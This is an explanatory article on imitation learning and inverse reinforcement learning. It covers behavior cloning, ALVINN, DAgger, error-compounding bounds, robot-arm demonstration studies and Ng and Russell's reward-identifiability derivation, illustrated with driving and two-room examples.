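# Inverse reinforcement learning and imitation learning from an expert who knows the objective

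## What the expert knows and what the learner must learn

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns a skill from records of a person or program that already has it. The system is called the learner, and the person or program is called the expert. The learner can copy what the expert did, or it can infer what the expert was trying to achieve and find its own way to achieve it. The second approach is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

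People use these methods because they can often do a task without being able to specify its objective. Parr (2024) illustrates this in the lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior* by asking what a cyclist optimizes while riding a bicycle, a question few cyclists could answer. In the standard setting, the expert does know what counts as success, at least well enough to act on it, and the learner does not.

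### Driving as a sequence of decisions

A parent teaches a teenager to drive by driving while the teenager watches, rather than by writing down a formula for good driving. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses this example to motivate its approach, and this section uses it to introduce the vocabulary.

The car's state at any moment includes its lane, its speed, and the positions of the other cars. The driver picks an action, such as braking or changing lanes. A new state follows, partly by chance, since other drivers do unexpected things. For each state and action, the transition probabilities give the probability of every possible next state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random.

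A reward function represents the driver's objective by assigning a number to each state (or to each state and action). Abbeel and Ng list some of what goes into it for a highway driver: a safe following distance, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not too many lane changes. They write the reward as a weighted sum of such features, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state s and w holds the weights. Although both could drive competently, neither believed he could write down the weights.

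Rewards that come later usually count for less. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward that lies t steps ahead by γ multiplied by itself t times. At γ = 0.99 per second, a reward one minute away counts for about 55 percent of its face value. The value of a policy from a starting state s₀ is the expected discounted total:

V(s₀) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

An optimal policy has the highest possible value from every state. The states, actions, transitions, reward and discount together form a Markov decision process, or MDP. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for a good policy by trial and error.

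The best policy for the same objective can change with the conditions. In an invented example, a driver stuck behind a slow truck earns 1 point a second for steady progress, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points at γ = 0.99. In front of the truck she would earn 1.2 points a second, worth 120. But overtaking carries a probability p of a crash, which loses her 1,000 points and ends the trip. Ignoring the few seconds the maneuver takes, overtaking is worth 120(1 − p) − 1,000p, which is more than 100 as long as p is below about 1.8 percent. On a dry road with p at 1 percent, she should overtake (108.8 points against 100). On an icy road with p at 3 percent, she should stay where she is (86.4 against 100).

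A demonstration is a recorded sequence of an expert's states and actions, written (s₀, a₀), (s₁, a₁), …. Some records contain only the states, and Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, call these "observations" to distinguish them from demonstrations. Neither kind contains rewards. For example, a camera and a steering log record where a car went and how the driver steered, but not how much she minded a near miss.

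### Copying the behavior or inferring the objective

*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen et al., 2018) divides the field in two according to what the learner extracts from the demonstrations.

Behavior cloning produces a policy by training a model to predict the expert's action in each recorded state, treating that action as correct. This is supervised learning, the same technique used to teach programs to label photographs.

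*A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) defines IRL as finding the reward function that best explains a set of demonstrations, given an MDP with the reward missing. Its running example is a car merging onto a crowded freeway. Recordings from real entry ramps show how drivers slow down and pick a gap, and the learner infers from them how a typical driver weighs safety against speed. A designer who wants a car that can merge must then compute a policy from the inferred reward.

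*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) points out that cloning doesn't need to assume the expert's actions are any good, whereas IRL must assume that the expert was pursuing some goal sensibly. Even with that assumption, the expert's actions may reveal little about her reward function. Suppose the learner records the driver overtaking the truck on the dry road, and knows every number in the example except her penalty for a crash. It can conclude only that the penalty is less than 1,880 points, so a great many reward functions fit what she did.

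The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning under that name in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). Control theorists already had a close relative, inverse optimal control, which Osa and colleagues trace to Kalman in 1964. Andrew Ng and Russell took up the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), where the task is to determine "the reward function being optimized" from measurements of an actor's behavior over time.

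Arora and Doshi report two of Russell's reasons for posing the IRL problem. The scientific reason was that IRL might supply models of human and animal behavior, since humans and animals seem to pursue objectives that nobody can observe directly. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) mention bees foraging and birds singing. The other reason was that a reward function carries over to new circumstances better than a policy does. A small change in the environment can make a policy useless, while the reward function still describes the goal.

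The icy road illustrates this second reason. A learner that cloned the driver on dry roads would have learned to overtake, and its training would give it no reason to stop when the road freezes. A learner that had the right reward and knew the new crash probability could recalculate and stay behind the truck. If it had instead settled on a crash penalty of 500 points, which also fits the dry-road behavior, it would still overtake on ice. Rawat and Rust make the general point that rewards which explain behavior equally well in one environment can predict different behavior in another.

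Experimental evidence supports the transfer argument. Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment by Fu and colleagues with a simulated four-legged "ant". After the researchers disabled two of its legs, a policy learned by pure imitation failed completely. The researchers had also inferred a reward, using a method built to separate the objective from the mechanics of the body, and by training on that reward the ant developed a new crawling gait. The theory behind the method is narrower than this result suggests, since it guarantees the right reward only when transitions are deterministic and the reward depends on the state alone. IRL has also worked at scale. According to Rawat and Rust, its largest published application is in Google Maps, where a model with 360 million parameters inferred route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

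Many projects do not need to learn the expert's reward. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir distinguished cases where the goal is to learn the reward, as when a company studies its customers' preferences, from apprenticeship learning, where the goal is a policy that does about as well as the expert. Abbeel and Ng proved that their apprenticeship learning algorithm comes close to the expert's performance, as measured by the expert's true reward, even though it may never recover that reward.

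Copying can also save time and memory. The expert is sometimes a program that runs slowly and uses a lot of memory, and Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that a compact neural network trained to imitate it can run in real time. Training such a network is usually faster than reinforcement learning, which may need millions of steps of trial and error. Where people already have a numerical objective, as in finance, Parr doubts that learning from observed behavior is sensible.

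### Three kinds of knowledge

"The expert knows how to do it" can mean three different things, and much of the confusion about imitation comes from running them together.

A woman taking a taxi to the station knows the objective, which is to catch the 9:40 train, preferably without getting carsick. The driver knows a fact she doesn't, that the bridge is closed. He also knows how to act well, which here means driving through wet, narrow streets without hitting anything. If she drove instead, with the same objective and a full list of road closures, she might still miss the train because she lacks his skill.

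Chess isolates the third kind of knowledge. The rules fix the objective, which Rawat and Rust write as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Both players see the whole board, but one can still beat the other because good moves are hard to find. This is also the kind of knowledge a machine can most easily get without an expert. Programs given the reward and the rules have learned to beat the best humans by playing against themselves.

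The facts include the current state of the world (is there ice on the road?) and how it responds to actions (how far does a car slide on ice?). An expert acts on her beliefs about these facts, which makes it harder to infer her objective from her behavior. The driver who overtook the truck showed that her objective deducts less than 1,880 points for a crash, provided she knew the true risk was 1 percent. If she wrongly believed the risk was 0.1 percent, the same maneuver shows only that the deduction is less than 19,880 points. The recording looks the same whether she is reckless or misinformed.

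Researchers can infer an expert's beliefs from behavior if they know the objective, just as they can infer the objective if they know the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers assumed that servers want to win the game. With that objective fixed, and some restrictions on the form the beliefs could take, they recovered what the players believed about how the direction of a serve affected their chances. Inferring both the objective and the beliefs from the same behavior requires further assumptions.

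In classical IRL, as Arora and Doshi describe it, the learner can fully observe the state and knows the available actions and the exact transition probabilities. It lacks only the objective, and once it has inferred that, it can compute how to act. Behavior cloning doesn't separate the expert's skill from her objective and beliefs, so a cloned policy reproduces all three, including any mistakes.

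### What the standard setting assumes

To infer reward from behavior, an algorithm needs a model of how behavior depends on reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) stress this requirement in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and add that the true relationship in humans is very complex. The standard model simplifies it with four assumptions.

The expert has a fixed objective, meaning that a single reward function governs all of the recorded behavior. A driver who cares about speed on weekdays and fuel on Sundays can still satisfy this assumption if the state includes the day of the week. The assumption fails for someone who hasn't decided what she wants, because she has no reward function to recover.

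The expert knows the objective and also acts on it well, or nearly so. Ng and Russell's original version assumed that the observed behavior was optimal. Abbeel and Ng assumed only that the expert tries to optimize her reward, "without necessarily succeeding". Many later methods assume that she is Boltzmann-rational, which means she chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so she makes serious errors less often than small ones. Some assumption of this sort is unavoidable, because if a driver's choices had no connection to her aims, no amount of footage would reveal those aims.

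The expert may also see things that are missing from the learner's records, but the model treats her action as a response to the recorded state. If she brakes for a child whom the camera missed, a cloned policy may learn to brake for no reason, and an IRL algorithm may infer that she dislikes speed. Economists who infer preferences from choices often drop this assumption. As Rawat and Rust explain, they suppose that the decision maker observes things the analyst does not, so a person who always picks her best option can look random to the analyst.

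Finally, the expert is assumed not to act differently because someone is watching. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) calls this "demonstration by expert", meaning that she does the task as well as she can in isolation, as if no robot existed. A driving instructor who brakes early and exaggerates her mirror checks violates this assumption, and is probably a better teacher for doing so. Demonstration can also be a clumsy way to communicate. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives the example of a person who wants coffee at eight every morning and would find it much easier to say so than to make the coffee herself for several days while a machine watches.

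The last two assumptions are hard to satisfy together. Strangers filmed on a freeway ramp aren't demonstrating driving to anyone, but they can see, hear and expect things the recording leaves out. A parent with a teenager in the passenger seat shares nearly the same view of the road, but almost certainly drives more carefully than usual.

Leaving skill aside, in the standard setting only the expert knows the objective, while both the expert and the learner know the facts (the top left cell of the table below).

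| | Both know the facts | The expert knows more of the facts | The learner knows more of the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Only the expert knows the objective** | A parent drives down a clear, familiar road while a teenager works out how she weighs speed against comfort. | A driver takes a detour after a phone call about a closed road; her passenger knows neither her destination nor the reason for the turn. | A tourist knows which sights she would enjoy; her new guide knows which ones are shut today. |
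| **Both know the objective** | A strong chess player shows a beginner how to win from a position they can both see. | A doctor who has read the patient's scan treats him in front of a student who has not; both want him to recover. | An ambulance driver heads for the hospital; the trainee beside her has the live traffic map. |

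## A self-steering van and robot arms: copying the expert's actions

Behavior cloning is the simplest way to use a demonstration, because the learner only has to predict the expert's actions. In the late 1980s a neural network trained this way steered a converted Chevy van around the campus of Carnegie Mellon University. Its designer soon ran into the main problem with cloning. A clone makes mistakes the expert never made, and these lead it into situations the expert never demonstrated.

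### ALVINN

*ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) described a network that turned a picture of the road into a steering direction. The name stands for Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network. The van carried a video camera, a laser range finder and the computers that ran the network.

The network had 1,217 input units. 960 of them held a 30-by-32-pixel camera image from the blue part of the color signal, where the road stood out best. Another 256 held a coarse grid of distances from the range finder, and one recorded whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. The inputs fed 29 hidden units, which combined them in weighted sums and passed the results to 46 output units. One output unit tracked the brightness of the road. The other 45 represented steering directions, from sharp left to sharp right, and the van steered in the direction whose unit had the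 highest activation.

The correct direction for each training image was the curve that would bring the van to the center of the road seven meters ahead. The output unit for that direction had a target of 1.00, and the targets for its neighbors decreased on both sides (0.89, 0.61, 0.32, 0.10), so a small miss counted as less of an error than a large one. The training algorithm, back-propagation, adjusted the weights step by step to bring the outputs closer to these targets.

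Pomerleau generated this training data with a program instead of recording a human driver. The program drew artificial roads, using nearly 200 parameters for such things as width, curvature and shadows. It was also the expert in this first version. Because it had drawn the road, it had the road's exact position, and it computed the steering needed to head for the middle, the objective Pomerleau had chosen. He trained the network on 1,200 of these pictures, giving it only the picture and the computed steering for each.

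After 40 passes through the training images, the network came within two units of the correct direction on about 90 percent of new artificial images. It also drove the real van at half a meter per second along a 400-meter path through the woods in sunny fall weather. Training took half an hour, while the university's other navigation groups had spent many months tuning conventional vision programs to a similar standard.

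Pomerleau described the drawbacks of the artificial roads in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. Drawing the pictures took about six hours of computer time. A network trained on gentle curves handled sharp ones poorly, and multi-lane roads would have needed a far more complicated drawing program. So he switched to training the network while a human expert drove, with the live camera image as input and the driver's current steering direction as the target.

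This created a new problem. A good driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recording contains no pictures taken from near the edge and no examples of steering back. When the network takes over and drifts a little, it receives an image unlike anything in its training data, and there is no reason to expect it to respond well. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the states in the training data and the states the learner encounters when it acts. Pomerleau had already written in the 1989 report that the network would need examples of recovery as well as of accurate driving.

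He solved this by creating them artificially. Software shifted each camera image sideways to make 14 more, in which the van appeared to be up to 1.75 meters too far left or right, in steps of a quarter of a meter. The software moved nearby parts of the road further than distant ones to keep the perspective right. It then corrected the steering direction for each shifted image. For example, if the driver was going straight and the altered image placed the van half a meter too far right, the target became a turn to the left.

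A second problem was that the network began to lose its ability to handle curves during long straight stretches. Pomerleau kept a pool of 200 training images and replaced 15 at a time, choosing the ten on which the network already did best and five at random. The random replacements removed images recorded while the driver was briefly steering wrong, which would otherwise have stayed in the pool because the network could never fit them. After about five minutes of training on a person's driving at 4 miles per hour, a smaller network with five hidden units could steer the van at its top speed of 20 miles per hour, including on stretches of road that were not in its training data.

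Pomerleau, rather than the driver, supplied the corrected steering directions. He knew that the objective was to stay in the middle, and he knew enough about steering to work out what a displaced van should do, so he put both into the training data. That was easy for a van on a road, but it's much harder to fake a picture of a robot arm that has just dropped a cup and to supply the right thing to do next.

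### How small errors compound

Suppose a clone picks the wrong action in a fraction ε of the states that the expert visits, averaged over a task of T steps. Each step receives a penalty between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). If each mistake added a penalty of 1 and had no further consequences, the expected total penalty would be Tε, which is 0.1 for ε = 0.001 and T = 100.

A mistake usually does have consequences, because the next state depends on the action. In the worst case, the first error takes the clone into states that the expert never visited, and it goes wrong at every remaining step. An error at step t then costs T − t + 1 points. If errors are equally likely at every step, the expected cost is at most

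ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2,

which is about 5 in the example.

It can be twice as bad as that, because ε is an average over the whole task and all the errors could fall on the first step. A clone that errs at the first step with probability Tε = 0.1 and otherwise copies the expert perfectly still has an average error rate of 0.001 on the expert's states. But one run in ten goes wrong at the first step and loses 100 points, so the expected loss is 10 points, which is T²ε.

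Nothing worse than this can happen. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general result, which Ross and Bagnell had proved in earlier work. Writing J for expected total cost, π\* for the expert's policy and π̂ for the clone's,

J(π̂) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε.

At a fixed error rate, then, a task ten times as long can cost a hundred times as much.

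### DAgger: the learner acts and the expert corrects

Pomerleau invented the states in which his network needed help. Ross and colleagues proposed finding them by letting the learner act. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains a first policy on the recorded states and actions.
2. That policy performs the task, mistakes included.
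3. For every state the policy reached, the expert gives the action she would have taken there.
4. The learner adds these pairs to everything it has collected so far and trains a new policy on the whole dataset.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for N rounds, and the policy that does best on validation data is the result.

In the early rounds, the expert can also take each action with a probability that shrinks from round to round. This stops a poor early policy from filling the dataset with states that a better one would never reach.

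To see why this helps, imagine that the learner performs the first t steps of a task and the expert finishes it. Postponing the handover by one step makes a difference only if the learner's action at that step differs from the expert's. Let ε now be the probability of this in the states the learner itself reaches, and let u be the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause when the expert handles everything afterwards. Each postponement adds at most uε. After T postponements the learner is doing the whole task, so

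J(π̂) ≤ J(π\*) + uTε.

Ross and colleagues proved that DAgger finds a policy that exceeds this bound by at most a constant that does not grow with T, if the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to uT. The proof assumes plenty of data in each round and a well-behaved training loss.

In the example, the term that grows with T is 0.1u, compared with 10 for plain cloning. On a wide road, the expert can undo a swerve in about three steps and loses 3 points, so u is 3 and the term is 0.3. Along a cliff edge, one wrong turn ruins the rest of the run, so u is 100 and the term is 10, the same as for plain cloning.

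The comparison makes DAgger look slightly better than it is, because ε is defined differently in the two bounds. In the bound for cloning, ε is the error rate on the expert's own states, while in the bound for DAgger it is the error rate of the best single policy on all the states that the successive learners reached. A policy that has to handle both the middle of the road and the ditch may well make more errors overall.

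Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a human supplied the correct joystick position for each image, and the learner predicted it using a linear function of the image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A learner trained only on the human's laps did not improve with more laps, because they were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. An earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which also let the learner influence where the expert gave advice, still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

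The expert in the second game, Super Mario Bros., was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly, so it had information the learner lacked. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so the plain clone had no examples of standing right up against one and often got stuck there. DAgger's learners got stuck too, but the planner then labeled those positions with the right move. DAgger's learners eventually covered about 3,000 units of distance per stage, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300.

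A third test was to read handwritten words letter by letter, using the previous letter as a clue to the next. Training with the correct previous letter always supplied gave 83.6 percent accuracy. Training with the program's own guess for the previous letter, as DAgger does, raised it to 85.5 percent. Language models also continue from their own earlier output, which is one reason to train them on it.

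DAgger requires the expert to be available for every round and to say how she would steer while the policy is steering, which is unnatural for a person. It also requires letting a half-trained policy control a real machine. Many robotics teams use a variant called learning from interventions, in which a person watches the robot and takes over when it is about to fail, and the learner trains on the corrections. This is safer, and easier for the expert. But it yields labels only where she stepped in, and if the learner treats everything else as approved, it will keep the mistakes that she noticed too late or thought too small to correct.

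### When the length of the task stops mattering

Plain cloning remained the most common method even though the T² bound makes it look like a poor choice for long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra found in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that a better analysis closes much of the gap.

They studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is also the usual loss for training language models. If the policy gave probability p to the action the expert took, the penalty is log(1/p), so being confidently wrong costs a great deal. Suppose the learner chooses among |Π| candidate policies, has n complete demonstrations, and can earn at most R in total on one run. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, the clone's expected total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

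8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of steps does not appear. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the shortfall is at most about 14 percent of R, whether the task takes 100 steps or 10,000.

The proof uses whole runs instead of single steps. A run is bad if the clone and the expert would disagree anywhere in it. They take the same actions until their first disagreement, so they also pass through the same states. The probability of a bad run is therefore the same whether the expert or the clone is in control, and the shift from the expert's states to the clone's causes no additional loss. A bad run loses at most R. Because the logarithmic loss adds up over the run, it directly bounds the probability of a bad run, which shrinks as n grows.

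This agrees with the earlier example, in which the clone went wrong in a tenth of all runs and lost 100 points each time, for an expected loss of 10 points. The earlier analysis combined two worst cases that cannot occur together. A given error rate per step does the most damage when the errors are spread out, with one fatal error in each of many runs. But with the logarithmic loss and a fixed number of demonstrations, the error rate can reach its worst-case value only if the errors are bunched in a few bad runs, and a bad run can lose no more than R however many errors it contains.

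The result has conditions:

- The expert's policy must be among the learner's candidates.
- The learner must use the same parameters at every step, as nearly all practical systems do. With a separate policy for each step, the factor log|Π| grows with T.
- The total reward must stay bounded as the task gets longer. If every step can earn a point, R equals T and the loss grows in proportion to T, which is still much better than T².
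- The expert must be consistent. If she acts partly at random, the loss shrinks only with the square root of n, and when every step can earn a point, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with T².

Foster and colleagues also proved that, under the first two conditions, being able to query the expert throughout learning gives no general advantage. They constructed a problem with two states, two actions and easy recovery from mistakes, in which every algorithm, even one with this access, loses on the order of T/n.

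That seems to contradict the racing game, where DAgger won easily. The most likely explanation is that the game did not meet the first condition. A linear function of a 25-by-19-pixel image almost certainly cannot reproduce a human's steering, so no number of perfect laps would have been enough. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not account for this kind of mismatch in practice. They also tested their theory on a simulated two-legged walker and the Atari game Beam Rider. In both, the clone's loss relative to the expert, adjusted for task length, did not grow as the task got longer.

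### Continuous actions

Foster and colleagues' proof counts any difference between two actions as a disagreement. That is reasonable for a button, which the player either presses or doesn't, but it also means that the expert and the clone disagree if one turns the wheel by 3.2 degrees and the other by 3.2001. A clone will hardly ever match a steering angle to the last decimal, so every run counts as bad and the proof guarantees nothing. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, made this precise with a class of functions that a learner can estimate to within 1/n from n examples but almost never match exactly.

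With continuous actions, it matters how large the errors are and whether they stay small. Simchowitz and colleagues studied systems in which errors should stay small, because disturbances die away exponentially fast both without any control and under the expert's control. They proved that simple clones still fail badly on some of these tasks. A simple clone here is one whose action depends smoothly on the current state alone, apart from any random noise, which must have the same distribution in every state. Over T steps, its error when it acts is at least a constant times 1.05^T times the error achievable on the expert's data, until it reaches a ceiling. The factor 1.05^T is about 131 at 100 steps and about 17,000 at 200.

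The proof uses two machines that the learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations. Each machine is stable if left alone and stays stable under its own expert's corrections, but each expert's corrections would make the other machine less stable. Doing nothing would be safe on both machines but would not reproduce what the expert did. So the learner has to choose a way of copying the expert, and on one of the two machines its small errors will then grow at every step.

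Inferring the objective would not help here. The theorem covers every method that learns only from demonstrations and returns a simple policy, including inverse reinforcement learning without further practice on the machine and even methods that are given the reward. The problem is that the learner doesn't know how this particular machine responds to its actions. If it did, it could rule out every policy that makes the machine unstable.

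The two papers therefore differ mainly in whether a clone can match the expert's action exactly. It can when the set of actions is finite, and then the length of the task may not matter. When actions are continuous it generally can't, and in the worst case its errors grow exponentially with the length of the task. The simulated walker in Foster and colleagues' experiments, however, has continuous actions, and its losses did not grow with the length of the task.

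Simchowitz and colleagues also identified ways to avoid compounding errors, two of which were already popular in robotics. One is action chunking, in which the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out before taking a new observation. It then reacts to its own deviations less often, which gives a stable machine time to settle. The other is a diffusion policy, which produces an action by starting from random noise and refining it. On a simulated version of the hard problem, errors compounded seriously under ordinary cloning. A diffusion policy did better, and one with chunks of four or eight actions did better still.

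Plain cloning also avoids the problem if the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out around the expert's usual path and the expert herself keeps the machine stable. Pomerleau's shifted images spread out his data in much the same way. But if the machine may be unstable when left alone and the demonstrations are not spread out, no method that learns only from them can rule out exponential growth in the error.

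### Robot arms in 2026

Robot arms now learn from people by the same basic method. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) measured how much data this takes, using an arm whose parts cost a few hundred dollars. The task was to pick up a green ball and put it in a basket within 30 seconds, ignoring two red balls. One operator demonstrated it by moving a second arm, which the robot arm copied. Cowling trained four widely used policies, all of which predict actions in chunks, on 12 to 200 of these demonstrations.

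| Policy | 12 demonstrations | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT (task training from scratch) | 1 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 18 of 40 | 37 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| π0.5 (pretrained on data from many robots) | 16 of 40 | 28 of 40 | 27 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 29 of 40 |
| SmolVLA (smaller, also pretrained) | 2 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 21 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Diffusion Policy (task training from scratch, pauses trimmed) | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 25 of 50 | 6 of 30 | 12 of 30 |

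Pretraining on other robots helped a lot with 12 or 25 demonstrations but gave no measurable advantage with 100 or more. ACT's failures moved to later stages of the task as the data grew. With 12 demonstrations it usually closed the gripper away from the ball. With 25 or 50 it usually reached the ball but often lost it, and with 100 it delivered nearly every ball it picked up. These results come from one task, one arm and one operator. Cowling also trained each policy for a fixed number of steps regardless of the amount of data, so the flat or falling numbers at 100 and 200 demonstrations may reflect too little training.

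Each demonstration began with a pause, typically 2.8 seconds long, before the operator moved the arm. Diffusion Policy learned to copy the pause, and because holding still left the arm in the same position, it kept holding still. It failed to start in 106 of 110 attempts. When Cowling cut the pauses out of the demonstrations and retrained the policy, it failed to start in only 15 of 150. The pause had nothing to do with the operator's objective, but nothing in the recordings showed that. ACT and π0.5 trained on the same pauses and always started, so the failure depends partly on how a policy learns.

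Copying a pause is a simple case of copying the motion and missing the intention. Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitator Game*, designed a benchmark to separate the two. The robot receives a video of a person doing a task and has to do the same in its own scene, which differs from the video by one of four degrees. If the person in the video makes tea with a tea bag, the robot may find:

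- the same objects in the same places (level 0)
- the same objects in a different layout (level 1)
- loose tea leaves instead of a tea bag (level 2)
- no tea at all, only matcha powder, which it has to mix instead of steep (level 3)

Four models were pretrained on paired human and robot recordings, then trained on ten robot demonstrations per task and tested on real robots. On average they succeeded in 42, 42, 39 and 29 percent of trials at levels 0 to 3. Zhou and colleagues call the drop from level 2 to level 3 a collapse, which overstates the change in the average. Most of the drop came from XSkill, the best model at the first three levels, which fell from 56 to 29 percent, while ACT stayed at 33. Failures at level 3 are also hard to interpret, because a robot might correctly infer that the person wants a hot drink but still handle the whisk badly.

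In simulation, none of the 15 model variants succeeded more than 13 percent of the time on entirely new tasks for which they had no robot demonstrations. The best version of ACT succeeded 81 percent of the time on tasks from its training set but only 2 percent of the time on new ones, even though the new ones were simpler. On real robots, the best score on new tasks was 29 percent. The researchers had adapted existing models for the test and trained only the parts that generate actions, so a purpose-built system might do better. *RoboDemo* (2026), a later method for following human demonstrations, uses the same simulated tasks for evaluation.

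A cloned policy also can't learn from its own failures, because a failed attempt shows what the robot did but not what it should have done. *Beyond Imitation* (Giridhar, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called Q-Planning. It leaves the cloned policy unchanged and trains a second, smaller network to predict how likely a proposed chunk of actions is to end in success. When the robot acts, the cloned policy proposes a few dozen chunks, the second network scores them, and the robot executes an average weighted heavily toward the high-scoring ones. The second network can train on failures as well as successes, since it learns from them which proposals should score low.

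After five rounds of practice on a real two-armed robot, the success rate rose from 40 to 90 percent for stacking cups and from 25 to 80 percent for inserting a wallet. Retraining the clone on its own successful attempts reached only 55 and 30 percent. The method cannot go far beyond what the clone already does, because the second network can only favor actions that the clone proposes. The demonstrations supply the movements, but the method also needs the objective, which it gets separately as a 1 for each successful attempt and a 0 for each failure.

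By December 2026, robots could learn some tasks without human demonstrations. *Cléo* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI agent that builds a simulation, generates data in it, trains a fast policy, and repeats the process until the policy works on a real robot. The resulting policies handle precise manipulation and coordinate several arms. Pomerleau's first version of ALVINN also learned from simulated data, but he had to write the simulator and the rule for correct steering himself. Cléo's agent builds its own simulator, so people mainly have to supply the objective.

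## A small grid world: many objectives fit the same behavior

In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether someone who watches an optimal controller can work out the objective it minimizes. Suppose an elevator's controller minimizes q times the squared distance from the target floor plus r times the squared force of the motor, added up over time. Doubling both q and r would not change the best way to move the elevator, so someone watching it move can recover at most their ratio.

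According to the lecture slides from McGill University, Kalman solved the problem for controllers with a single input, and Boyd and colleagues covered the general case with linear dynamics and quadratic costs in 1994. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) notes that economists took up similar questions in the 1970s, such as how to infer wages from firms' demand for labor.

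Ng and Russell asked Kalman's question about Markov decision processes in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In the simplest version, the learner knows the transition probabilities and what the expert, who acts optimally, would do in every state. Even with this information, the learner cannot determine the expert's reward function from her behavior.

### When is a policy optimal?

Ng and Russell found the exact condition that a reward must meet for the expert's policy to be optimal. It uses these symbols:

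- R is a column of n numbers, the reward for being in each of the n states.
- P_a is an n-by-n table for action a. Row s gives the probability of each next state if she takes action a in state s.
- a₁ is the expert's action. She may of course do different things in different states, but the learner can relabel the actions so that hers is always number one.
- γ is the discount factor, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a column of numbers unchanged when it multiplies it.

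The derivation, which Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) set out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, takes three steps. First, let V be the column of values that the expert gets from each state by always taking a₁. She collects the reward of the current state, then the discounted value of the next one:

V = R + γP_a₁V, so V = (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R.

The inverse always exists because γ is less than 1. Its entry in row s and column s′ is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ when starting from s, so the formula multiplies these expected visit counts by rewards.

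Second, a₁ is optimal everywhere exactly when no single switch to another action would help. The reward for the current state is the same whatever she does, so only the next state matters. For every other action a, each row must satisfy

P_a₁V ≥ P_aV.

Third, substituting the formula for V gives the condition:

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

This is one inequality for each state and each alternative action. A grid of 25 squares with four actions has 75 of them.

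Two states are enough to see how weak the condition is. An expert moves between rooms A and B by pressing one of two buttons. From either room, one button takes her to A and the other takes her to B. She always presses the B button. With γ = 0.9, the tables are (rows and columns in the order A, B):

- P_a₁ = [0 1; 0 1], since her button always leads to B
- P_a = [1 0; 1 0], since the other always leads to A
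- (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ = [1 9; 0 10]

If she starts in A, she spends one step there and then 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 discounted steps in B. So V(A) = R(A) + 9R(B) and V(B) = 10R(B). Both rows of the condition become V(B) − V(A) ≥ 0, which simplifies to

R(B) ≥ R(A).

The same thing happens for any γ. A reward of 0 in A and 1 in B fits the behavior, as does −100 in A and −3 in B. A reward of 0 in both rooms also fits, because every policy is then optimal.

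### Picking one reward

Since the condition leaves infinitely many rewards, Ng and Russell added two preferences of their own. They wanted a reward under which the expert's action beats the next best action by as much as possible, and they wanted small rewards, preferably zero in most states. The learner therefore maximizes

(sum over states of the margin between a₁ and the next best action) − λ · (sum over states of |R(s)|),

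subject to the condition above and a limit, −Rmax ≤ R(s) ≤ Rmax. Without the limit, doubling the reward would double the margin and there might be no best answer. The problem can be written as a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve quickly.

In the two rooms, the quantity to maximize is 2(R(B) − R(A)) − λ(|R(A)| + |R(B)|). The solution is Rmax in B and −Rmax in A if λ is below 2, but the useless zero reward if λ is above 2, because the penalty then outweighs the margin. Zhu and colleagues proved that every problem of this kind has such a threshold, and they suggest searching for a λ just below it. They also note that a designer who knows the reward cannot be negative can include that in the limits, which here would give 0 in A and Rmax in B.

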